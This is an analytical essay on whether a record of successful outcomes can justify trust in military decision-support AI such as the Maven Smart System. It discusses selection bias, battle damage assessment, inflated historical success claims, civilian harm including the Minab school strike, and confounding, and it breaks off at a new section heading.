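# Can a record of successful outcomes justify trust in a military decision-support AI?

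## What is being claimed when a military AI is said to have a high success rate?

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves the decision to a human. Older systems used hand-written rules that encoded doctrine and expert knowledge, while newer ones rely on machine learning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the newer systems as software that uses a variety of AI tools to ingest, generate, share and act upon information. Targeting gets most of the attention, but CSET has also examined resupplying Army fires units with ammunition and planning the daily air sorties, which has run on a 72-hour timeline for decades.

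A commander who gets advice from a decision-support AI needs some reason to believe it. One natural reason is its record. Officers may have followed its plans a few hundred times, for example, and succeeded in most of those operations. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the record measures, which is easiest to see by following a recommendation from the data to the result.

### From data to result

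The software recommends a course of action, which is a plan for carrying out a stated military task, including the forces, timing, route and weapons. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes the official procedure staffs follow to produce one. They begin with mission analysis, using the higher headquarters' order to work out what the unit has to achieve and under what constraints. Then they develop several courses of action, wargame each one against the enemy's most likely plan, and compare the results so that the commander can choose. An operation order has five parts: the situation, the mission, its execution, supply, and command and signals.

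In their worked example, a battalion must secure a hill and a road. The ridges run across the line of advance and favour the defender, while the road runs along it and helps the attacker. The enemy has two companies and a platoon forward and about another company behind. A course of action would specify who moves where, when, and with what support. Real plans are much more complicated, increasingly so for larger units.

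Park and colleagues propose that AI take over all of these steps and rank the candidate plans by several criteria, including their probability of success. That probability would be a forecast from a simulation of the battle. People could reasonably call either this forecast or a count of real operations that went well a "success rate", but the two should not be confused.

The software does not control what happens after it recommends a plan. A human approves, changes or rejects the plan, units carry it out well or badly, the enemy reacts, and someone then judges what the operation achieved. A claim that the AI has a high success rate therefore credits the AI alone with successes that also depend on these later steps.

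### Maven in the Iran campaign

The best-known working example is the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts review drone footage. US forces used it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

Maven's first function in the war on Iran was to combine radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, already drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic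 and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

CSIS reconstructs the next steps largely from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, so practice in combat may have differed somewhat. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box. The user selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the effects through the same system. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, ran on top of this system during the campaign. Klare reports that commanders could use the two together to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, and that after an attack the combined system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

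Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls what Maven produces a "course of action". As Klare describes it, Maven found the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generated a direction of attack, a choice of munition and similar details. This is a plan for one strike, which is much smaller than the battalion plan above. A record of a thousand such plans would provide little evidence about the software's ability to plan a ground offensive.

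DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) covered a video in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." It is harder to establish how much thought went into each approval. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war has increased that worry, although AI's role in the strike remains disputed.

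The tempo was high. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a count of about 6,000, and the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) reports more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. According to General Dan Caine in Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), about 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets that forces engaged in real time. A tool that shortens the time from detection to strike presumably matters most for targets of that sort.

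But these are counts of strikes. The White House sorts them by kind of target (more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, more than 1,500 air defence sites and so on) and does not mention Maven or AI. Officials elsewhere credit Maven with helping in the 13,000, but "helping" could cover anything from choosing the target to displaying it on a map. No success rate has been published so far, and there appear to be no public figures for how many recommendations Maven made, how many officers turned down, or how many of those they followed achieved their aim. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how the system had performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

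### The claim as a probability

Suppose that the missing figures did exist. The claim that a system has a high success rate would then be a claim about a conditional probability:

P(success | recommended and followed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the expression is the probability that an operation meets its stated aim, given that the system recommended the plan and the commander followed it. The estimate is the share of operations that succeeded among those in which the commander followed the system's recommendation.

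Suppose that over a year, commanders face 1,000 situations in which they could use a plan. The system offers a plan in 600 of them. The commanders follow 300 of these plans and reject the other 300. Of the 300 operations that follow the system's plan, 270 succeed, so the success rate for followed plans is 90%.

The 90% success rate covers only the 300 plans that officers followed, not the 300 they rejected. The number of good plans among all 600 could be anywhere from 270 (45%), if every rejected plan would have failed, to 570 (95%), if every one would have worked. The record of followed plans can't show where in that range the true figure lies. Officers presumably reject plans for reasons, and if they are good at spotting bad ones, the 90% measures the combined performance of the officers and the software. A force that mistook it for the software's own success rate and stopped checking plans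 could have many more failures than it expected.

The success rate also leaves out the 400 situations in which the system offered no plan. Software that makes recommendations only when the information is clear and the task is routine can build up an excellent record, but its users may most want help in the other cases.

The largest omission is the counterfactual: what would have happened in the same 300 situations if the commanders had not followed the advice. Call the success rate that they would have had there without the system the baseline rate. Then:

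effect of the advice = P(success | recommended and followed) − baseline rate in the same situations

Suppose commanders followed the software's advice in 300 cases and succeeded in 270, a 90% success rate. Whether the advice helped depends on the baseline, which is how often their own plans would have worked. If their plans would have worked in 240 cases, the baseline is 80% and the advice gained them 30 successes. If their plans would have worked in 285, the baseline is 95% and following the advice led to 15 fewer successes. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because each situation happens once and the commander does only one thing in it.

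The other terms are also ambiguous. An officer may accept the target that the software proposes but change the munition or wait an hour. Unless evaluators decide beforehand whether that counts as following the advice, they will tend to count successes as advice followed and failures as advice modified. "The system" can also change, and Maven's record with one language model does not automatically carry over to Maven with another. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over the terms on which it could use Claude, and it has been lining up other companies' models as replacements.

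### Viable, successful, and better because of the advice

People who praise these systems tend to run together three different claims.

One possible claim is that the plans are viable, meaning that experts judge them tactically sound and possible for units to carry out. Viability is by far the easiest thing to measure because nobody has to execute the plan, and the US Air Force has had plans graded in roughly this way in its planning experiments. A viable plan can still fail because the enemy does something unexpected or the intelligence was out of date, and a plan that the graders mark down sometimes works.

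Another claim is that the operations succeed. General Caine made this kind of claim in the White House's statement when he said that the joint force had achieved the objectives the president set. Even this is open to argument, since O'Connor found a conclusive outcome still out of reach nearly nine months after the war began. Taken at face value, Caine's claim is about the campaign, which also had some 10,200 air sorties and a great deal of firepower behind it, and its truth does not depend on whether Maven contributed anything.

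The strongest claim is that operations succeed more often because of the advice. This is the claim buyers care about, and people often make it in passing. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) relays an example from Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command. He credited AI with cutting the time it takes threat intelligence to reach the cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, and so making American crews safer. The time saved can be measured directly. The gain in safety is very plausible, but confirming it would require knowing which aircraft Iran would have hit if the warnings had come later.

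Claims of this sort already influence procurement. Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) reported that when Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven in November 2026, worth about $300 million, its defence minister said Palantir's technology had played an important role in helping Ukraine hold out against Russia. He may be right, but the fact that Ukraine held out does not by itself show how much the technology contributed, because Ukraine has also had Western weapons, a mobilised population and its own drone industry.

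The best public comparison of work with and without Maven comes from an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This result is impressive and supports the claim that Maven lets far fewer people do the same targeting work, but it does not show whether the resulting operations go better.

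Advice with a low success rate can also be more useful than advice with a high one. Advice that raises the success rate of desperate missions from 20% to 40% is extremely valuable, even though most of them still fail. Advice on strikes against an enemy with no air defences left may have a 98% success rate without making success any more likely.

### Why a record appeals to commanders

The word "trust" is often used to mean trustworthiness or reliance. Trust is an attitude, the commander's belief that the advice is good. A system is trustworthy if its advice is good enough, in the conditions of use, to deserve that belief. Reliance is acting on the advice. An officer with ten seconds to decide may rely on software that he does not trust at all. Another may trust it completely but have orders not to use it.

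Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He attributed the demand to people seeing how powerful the system is. The user count is evidence that people rely on Maven, and his explanation, if correct, is evidence that they trust it. Neither is evidence that Maven is trustworthy, which is what a record of successful outcomes is supposed to provide.

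A success rate is attractive as evidence because it can be assessed without knowing how the model works. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military testing from the Center for a New American Security, lists the difficulty of explaining how AI systems select courses of action among the challenges peculiar to them. Park and colleagues want the software to justify each predicted outcome and indicate the phase of the operation in which an advantage or a weakness appears, so that the commander can judge whether the plan is the best one. Such explanations would be hard for a large neural network to provide and for a commander with little time to evaluate.

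A record of outcomes avoids all this. The commander needs to know only what the system recommended and how things turned out, without seeing the vendor's code or having a degree in machine learning. This is more or less how he judges a staff officer, whose thinking he cannot inspect either. Outcomes, if he can get them, are also closer to what he wants to know than technical measures are. CNAS warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, so a high score for recognising vehicles in test images does not establish whether the advice based on it works in the field.

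An officer who knows only that 270 of the software's last 300 plans worked has to hope that the next situation resembles the past ones. If he also knew that the software recommends a certain route because the bridge is lightly defended, he could notice when the defenders came back and that reason no longer applied.

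## What counts as success, and can it be verified in war?

The example above gave the number of successes as 270 out of 300. In practice, someone has to decide whether each operation worked. That person has to know what the operation was for, usually has to judge it from what can be seen from the air, and often works for the command that carried it out. If these judgements are wrong, the success rate is wrong too, however many operations it covers.

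### Seven scores for one recommendation

Suppose the software recommends bombing a radar site so that aircraft can fly past it that night, and the commander agrees. There are at least seven ways to score the result.

| Level | Question about the radar strike |
|---|---|
| Identification | Was the object really a working radar? |
| Weapon hit | Did the bomb land where the crew aimed it? |
| Functional effect | Did the radar stop working, and for how long? |
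| Mission aim | Did the aircraft get past safely? |
| Campaign aim | Did raids like this one break the enemy's air defences? |
| Political aim | Did the war achieve what the government started it for? |
| Harm to civilians | Whom else did the bomb kill or injure? |

A strike can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The bomb may destroy a real radar that the enemy has already backed up with a mobile one. Or it may miss, and the aircraft get past anyway because the radar crew are asleep. Harm to civilians needs a separate score because a strike can achieve all its aims and still kill people living nearby.

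It is fairly quick to check whether a target was identified correctly and hit. Campaign and political aims matter much more, but thousands of other decisions affect them, so they provide very little evidence about any one recommendation. The mission aim is probably the best measure for a record of advice, because it is the highest-level aim that a single plan can still largely determine. But the result also depends heavily on how the staff word the aim. If the order is simply to destroy the radar, destroying it counts as a success even if the enemy shoots down the aircraft. A unit that wants a good record can also set itself easy aims.

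### The Iran campaign at different levels

The war on Iran scores very differently on different measures of success. Striking 1,000 targets in a day and 13,000 in the opening weeks is a very high output. The first day's strikes also killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, which must count as a success for whoever planned that attack.

But Khamenei's son now leads the country. O'Connor reports that in late November 2026 Iran was still striking at US forces in the region and at the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz, which remained effectively under blockade. Admiral Cooper had told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. A force that has hit nearly everything on its list without getting a conclusive result has an excellent record of striking targets but a poor record in the wider war.

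Steven Feldstein, the former official at Carnegie, thinks that leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. He told O'Connor that the targeting systems generate as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether striking more of them wins the war. Turse (2026) had already argued in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. In August, Arquilla (2026) concluded in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed again, even with help from AI. General Caine, as described earlier, had said the joint force achieved its objectives. He and the critics may partly be judging success at different levels, since a force can destroy the targets in its orders without the government getting what it wanted.

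Whether an outcome counts as a success also depends on when it is scored. Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death*, though a scathing opinion piece, described the war as over after 108 days, with a memorandum signed on June 15 and the strait open again. An evaluator working that week would have counted the strait as a success, but would have had to reverse that judgment by November.

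Maven may still have given good advice. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did the tasks they were built for, and it would be unfair to blame targeting software for failing to achieve a war aim that targeting could not achieve.

### Maven's 60%

People who cannot get outcome figures often cite the accuracy of one component instead. The best-known figure for Maven is that it identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated it during the Iran war and credited it to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) excerpted that report on February 29 of that year, two years before the war began, so the 60% figure does not measure Maven's performance over Iran.

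Reports of the number also disagree about the conditions in which accuracy drops. Military Times says it fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, applies the 30% to deserts, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. But *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg story by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the training data emphasise deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere.

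Earlier figures vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% on drone video a week into Maven's first combat trials in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its early use in Somalia. Both could be true, since the footage was different and the definition of a correct detection may have been too.

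That definition matters because people could describe two different results as 60% accuracy. If there are 100 tanks in the images and the software finds 60, it has missed 40. If it marks 100 objects as tanks and only 60 are tanks, it has raised 40 false alarms. A missed tank is a lost opportunity, but a false alarm could lead forces to bomb a farmer's truck.

Neither figure is a success rate for operations, because other things happen between the yellow box on the screen and the result. In the case with 40 false alarms, if human reviewers approve 57 of the 60 real tanks and only 4 of the 40 mistakes, the force attacks 61 objects, of which 57 are tanks. Then 93% of its attacks are on real targets, even though only 60% of the objects the software flagged were tanks.

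Losses along the way can also make good components add up to a mediocre result. Suppose the identification is right 95% of the time, the weapon hits in 90% of those cases, the hit disables the target in 80% of those, and disabling it achieves the mission aim in 70% of those. Then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

and fewer than half of the recommendations work as intended, although every component looks respectable.

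The software's confidence rating is not a safe substitute either. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90%, according to a general cited by Military Times. He blamed the training data.

### How battle damage assessment works and errs

Armed forces estimate what a strike achieved through battle damage assessment, which US doctrine divides into three steps. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, often within hours and from the weapon's own camera or a drone overhead. Then they estimate the functional damage, or whether the target can still do its job. Finally, they assess the effect on the larger system the target belonged to, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply. The later steps need more evidence, such as satellite pictures taken over several days or intercepted conversations,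 and their results are less certain.

Assessors can underestimate or overestimate what a strike achieved. A bunker-penetrating bomb may wreck everything inside but leave only a small hole in the roof, so the bunker looks almost untouched from above. A burnt-out tank may have been a wooden decoy, or a wreck from last week that another pilot has already claimed. A strike can also destroy a building and still fail because the enemy moved the equipment out the night before. Cloud and smoke can hide the damage, and a busy air force would usually rather send its drones to the next target than use them to check the last one.

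These mistakes probably do not cancel out. Crews and commanders would rather report a hit than a miss. Forces also tend to strike a target again if it looks intact, but give no further attention to one that looks destroyed. Errors that hide a failure therefore go uncorrected for longer than those that hide a success.

Maven, as described above, can help both to propose a strike and to process the damage reports afterwards, which makes its success harder to verify. If its database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, an analyst who relies on the same database will conclude that a barracks was destroyed. The recommendation and the assessment then contain the same mistake, and further strikes assessed the same way will not expose it.

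### Official figures that fell on review

On February 15, 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot missile factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they engaged (98%). After the war, the US Army claimed that Patriots had succeeded against about 80% of the Scuds they engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, and in 1992 it lowered these figures to 70% and 40%. The US General Accounting Office (1992), which audits the government for Congress, then found that only about 9% of the engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

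The 9% figure is the share that the auditors could support with the best evidence, not the true success rate. They titled their report *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT, who studied television footage of the engagements, thought the real number of kills might be close to zero, and the Army disputed their method. Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "intercepted". An Army general, defending the president's claim before Congress, said it meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. An interception in that sense did not show whether the warhead went off, which was what mattered to people living in Tel Aviv.

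The same war produced a similar gap between reported and verified success for the F-117 stealth bomber. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the manufacturer reported that 80% of its bombs had hit. The General Accounting Office (1997) reviewed the records in *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign* and put the rate between 41% and 60%. About a third of the reported hits had no corroborating evidence or conflicted with other data. A planner who believed the 80% figure would have sent too few aircraft, even though the auditors still considered the F-117 highly effective and 60% was very good by the standards of earlier wars.

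After the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, reported successful strikes on 93 tanks, 153 armoured personnel carriers and 389 artillery pieces and mortars. In *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, Barry and Thomas (2000) published the findings of a US Air Force team that had searched the ground on foot and by helicopter and found 14 destroyed tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces. Serbian troops had built decoys, including guns made from logs and old truck wheels. NATO's defenders replied that the Serbs had towed many wrecks away. This is plausible, so 14 tanks is better read as a minimum, but towing is unlikely to account for all of the other 79.

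These cases are famous partly because the numbers fell so far, so it would be wrong to assume that every official success rate is equally inflated. In each case, reviewers needed time and access to go through the tapes and engagement records or walk the ground, which nobody could do properly while the fighting lasted. A commander using last month's record to decide whether to trust today's advice has only the early figures.

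### Counting dead civilians

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths can differ by even more. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and compared their findings with the records of the US-led coalition against the Islamic State. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, which is 31 times the rate implied by the coalition's own figures, about one in 157. Their sites were in a few areas around Mosul, so the ratio may not hold for the whole campaign, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

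The military sometimes initially reports a failure as a success. American officials said that a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The New York Times found that the strike had killed ten members of one Afghan family. A record compiled that evening would have counted it as a success.

A military may also be unable to tell which strikes its AI contributed to. On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces attacked about 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped to identify them. One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when the strike hit it. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence, dated almost a year after the strike. When Airwars and *The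 Independent* asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes. If that is true, nobody can confidently include al-Rawi's death in the AI's record or exclude it.

### Ukraine's video records

Better measurement is possible. Ukrainian drone units film most of their attacks because the pilots fly by camera. Under a scheme that began in 2024, units upload the footage to a central system, officials check it and award points, and the units spend the points on drones and other equipment. In 2025 a damaged tank earned 20 points and a destroyed one 40. Someone other than the pilot therefore decides whether the tank was destroyed, and the video remains available for review. NATO had no comparable check for most of its claims in Kosovo.

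The archive has its own selection problem because units get nothing for uploading a miss, so hits are much better documented than attempts. A unit with 60 confirmed hits may have flown 80 drones or 600, and nobody can calculate its success rate without knowing how many. Video also records explosions better than it records what they achieved. Because the points buy equipment, crews have a reason to prefer high-scoring targets, which may not be the ones they need to hit under the brigade's plan.

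Camouflage is another reason to include failures in the record, because footage of confirmed hits would not show how many targets a system missed. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### The school in Minab

The strike that has most shaped the argument over AI targeting hit a primary school on the first morning of the war on Iran. February 28 was a school day, and hundreds of children are believed to have been at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a city about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. When news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, the staff began calling parents to pick up their children. Some children were still waiting when several munitions hit the compound, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet,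 AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Explosives struck at least five buildings and collapsed the school.

Sources disagree on how many people died at the Minab school. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media had settled on 168. After months of checking names, Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. Klare gives more than 170. The exact number may never be known, because the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable, foreign reporters could not reach the site, and Iran had shut down the internet.

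The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall built sometime from 2013 to 2016 separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, and by 2026 the school had its own website. US databases still classified the site as a Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

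Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The last reviews were hurried because the collapse of negotiations with Iran left planners only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon inquiry. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all looked at the proposed target, and confidence that it was military stayed high. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether anyone requested the optional check of the intelligence behind the target.

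Sources disagree about the AI's role in the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built up over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. On this account, people made the mistake, and an AI that compared old and new satellite pictures or searched the internet might have prevented it. Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, said that Pentagon investigators named over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistencies in the data.

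Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The company says that there is no evidence against the software and that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. According to Bloomberg, it has since built features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. These accounts are compatible, since Maven may have processed the entry as designed and officers may have trusted it more because it came through Maven.

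The Pentagon's inquiry would help settle this, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November. The inquiry began in March, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials said it had been all but complete for several months. President Trump has said he does not think the strike was American, although WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, notes that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

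If Central Command had been keeping a success record for Maven, a scorer who had only the targeting file would presumably have reached very different answers from one who knew what the building was.

| Level | From the targeting file | With the facts now public |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Correct, a Guard facility | Wrong, a primary school |
| Weapon hit | Yes | Yes |
| Functional effect | Facility destroyed | No military function to destroy |
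| Mission aim | Achieved | Failed |
| Harm to civilians | None recorded | More than 150 dead |

It is hard to say how long the strike would have stayed wrongly recorded as a success. According to the Bloomberg investigation that DeCamp cites, Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, so an honest scorer there could have corrected the entry quickly. The findings are still unpublished, so a scorer who waited for them would not have corrected it yet. Minab was also an unusually visible mistake. If the bombs had hit an empty school at night, or a house with one family in it, the strike might have stayed in the record for years as a destroyed Guard facility.

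If Maven recommended the strike, it belongs in Maven's record as a failure, although Palantir could reasonably object that a stale database entry is not a software failure. A commander who follows the advice on his screen relies on the software and the data together, and he wants to know how often the combination works. If the record leaves out failures that came from bad data, it should also leave out successes that came from good data, and then very little would remain.

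Even then, the failure would hardly have changed the success rate. One failure among the first day's 1,000 targets lowers the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and one among 13,000 lowers it by less than a hundredth of a point. A system could fail this way every week and keep a success rate above 99%, so civilian deaths need to be counted separately, where no number of destroyed radars can offset them.

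### Agreeing on the score beforehand

In most of these cases, people argued about what success meant after they already had a stake in the answer. The remedy is to write down the criteria before the operation and have someone independent apply them.

For the radar strike, the staff might record that the mission succeeds if all the aircraft pass the site between two and four in the morning without the radar tracking them. They would name the evidence they will use to judge this, such as the aircraft's own warning receivers, and set two dates for scoring the mission, the second late enough that better evidence may have come in. They would also log what the software recommended and what the commander changed, so that this could still be checked two years later. Any credible report of civilian deaths would reopen the assessment.

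The criteria also have to cover operations whose outcomes can't be confirmed. Suppose that out of 300 operations, the scorer confirms 200 successes and 40 failures, and cannot tell what happened in the other 60. Leaving those 60 out gives a success rate of 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 67%, if they all failed, to 87%, if they all succeeded. The result should be reported as that range. Since failures in enemy territory are often harder to confirm than successes, there is some reason to suspect that the true rate is nearer the lower end.

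Independent review is harder to arrange than paperwork. Central Command carried out the Minab strike, commissioned the investigation into it and was reviewing the findings at the time of the Associated Press report. The Army also investigated its own handling of the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on March 1. The investigators noted that combined forces had intercepted most of the Iranian strikes and concluded that the Army had made every effort to prevent loss of life, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Some bereaved families and a surviving officer dispute this, pointing to warnings and thin defences. The Army may be right, but it is poorly placed to judge its own conduct.

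A better scorer would have security clearance and access to the logs, and would answer to neither the command nor the vendor. Government auditors did this job for the Patriot and the F-117, but only after the war. A scorer could not examine 340 strikes a day in depth, but a random sample of a few in every hundred would be enough, as long as the scorer picks the sample and the command cannot swap out strikes that look bad.

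Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. If the criteria for success were fixed early, a general could still change the aim halfway through, sometimes with good reason, but the scorer could report the result against both aims and everyone could see when the aim had changed.

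## Would the operation have succeeded without the AI's advice?

Even if an honest scorer confirmed that 270 of the 300 operations in which commanders followed the AI's advice succeeded, he could not tell whether the advice helped. He would need to know how often the commanders' own plans would have succeeded, and nobody carried out those plans.

### The outcome that never happened

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Every situation has two of them. Y(followed) is the result if the commander follows the advice, and Y(not followed) is the result if he does what he would have done without it. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The effect of the advice in that situation is then

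Y(followed) − Y(not followed)

which is 1 if the advice turns a failure into a success, −1 if it turns a success into a failure, and 0 if the operation would have ended the same way regardless.

In the radar strike example, the commander bombs the site, the aircraft get past, and Y(followed) is 1. If the radar crew were asleep, Y(not followed) was also 1 and the bombing made no difference to the mission. But the aircraft flew only once, after the bombing, so Y(not followed) remains unknown. Better satellites would not help, because the flight without the bombing never happened.

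A single operation therefore cannot reveal the effect, but it may be possible to estimate an average. The average effect is

average of Y(followed) over all situations − average of Y(not followed) over the same situations

A military record contains something that looks very similar, namely the success rate when commanders followed the advice and the success rate when they did not. The trouble is that these rates come from different situations, and the commanders chose which situations went into which group. The difference between them has two parts:

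difference in the record = effect of the advice + (baseline rate in the followed cases − success rate in the other cases)

The part in brackets is the difference that would appear even if the advice did nothing. It can easily be larger than the effect of the advice.

### Harmful advice with a good record

Suppose commanders face 200 situations, 100 easy and 100 hard. Without the software, they would have a 95% chance of success in each easy situation and a 50% chance in each hard one. Following the software's advice lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points in either kind. Commanders follow it in 90 of the easy situations and 20 of the hard ones.

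| | Advice followed | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 successes in 90 (90%) | 9.5 successes in 10 (95%) |
| Hard | 9 successes in 20 (45%) | 40 successes in 80 (50%) |
| All | 90 successes in 110 (81.8%) | 49.5 successes in 90 (55%) |

(These are expected numbers, which is why there is half a success.)

A raw record contains only the bottom row, which makes the harmful advice look about 27 points better than no advice. In the 110 cases where commanders followed the advice, they would have succeeded 86.8% of the time on their own, so the advice lowered their success rate by 5 points. But these cases were easier than the others, and the success rate without advice was 31.8 points higher in them. Adding −5 and 31.8 gives the 26.8 points in the record. A general who saw only the bottom row might order everyone to follow the software every time. He could then expect 135 successes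 in 200 cases, compared with 145 without the software.

This distortion is called confounding. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) define a confounder as any information that influenced a decision and also affected its outcome. For example, sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and are also more likely to die, so a treatment that saves lives can appear to kill people. In this case, the confounder is the difficulty of the military operation.

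Confounding can also make good advice look bad. Suppose commanders follow the software mainly when they are desperate, in 20 easy cases and 90 hard ones, and its advice raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points in both kinds of case. They then succeed in about 63% of the cases where they follow it and 90% of the others, so the advice appears to lower the success rate by 27 points even though it helps.

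Comparing operations of similar difficulty correctly shows that the advice is harmful, but only because the example states which operations were easy. In the table, easy operations succeed 90% of the time with the advice and 95% without it, and hard ones succeed 45% and 50% of the time. Suppose instead that the staff label each operation easy or hard and are right 80% of the time, which would be quite good in the middle of a war. Operations labeled easy now succeed about 88% of the time with the advice and 65% without it, and those labeled hard succeed about 69% and 51% of the time. The harmful advice still looks 17 to 23 points better in both groups.

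Commanders often follow or reject advice for reasons that nobody writes down. A commander may know that one of his companies is exhausted, or have a bad feeling about a source. More elaborate methods reweight the recorded cases or look for natural experiments, but reweighting also works only if the right information was recorded. Gottesman and colleagues warn that no statistical test can verify that a dataset includes every confounder. Someone who knows the work has to judge whether anything important is missing.

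### Advice the commander already agreed with

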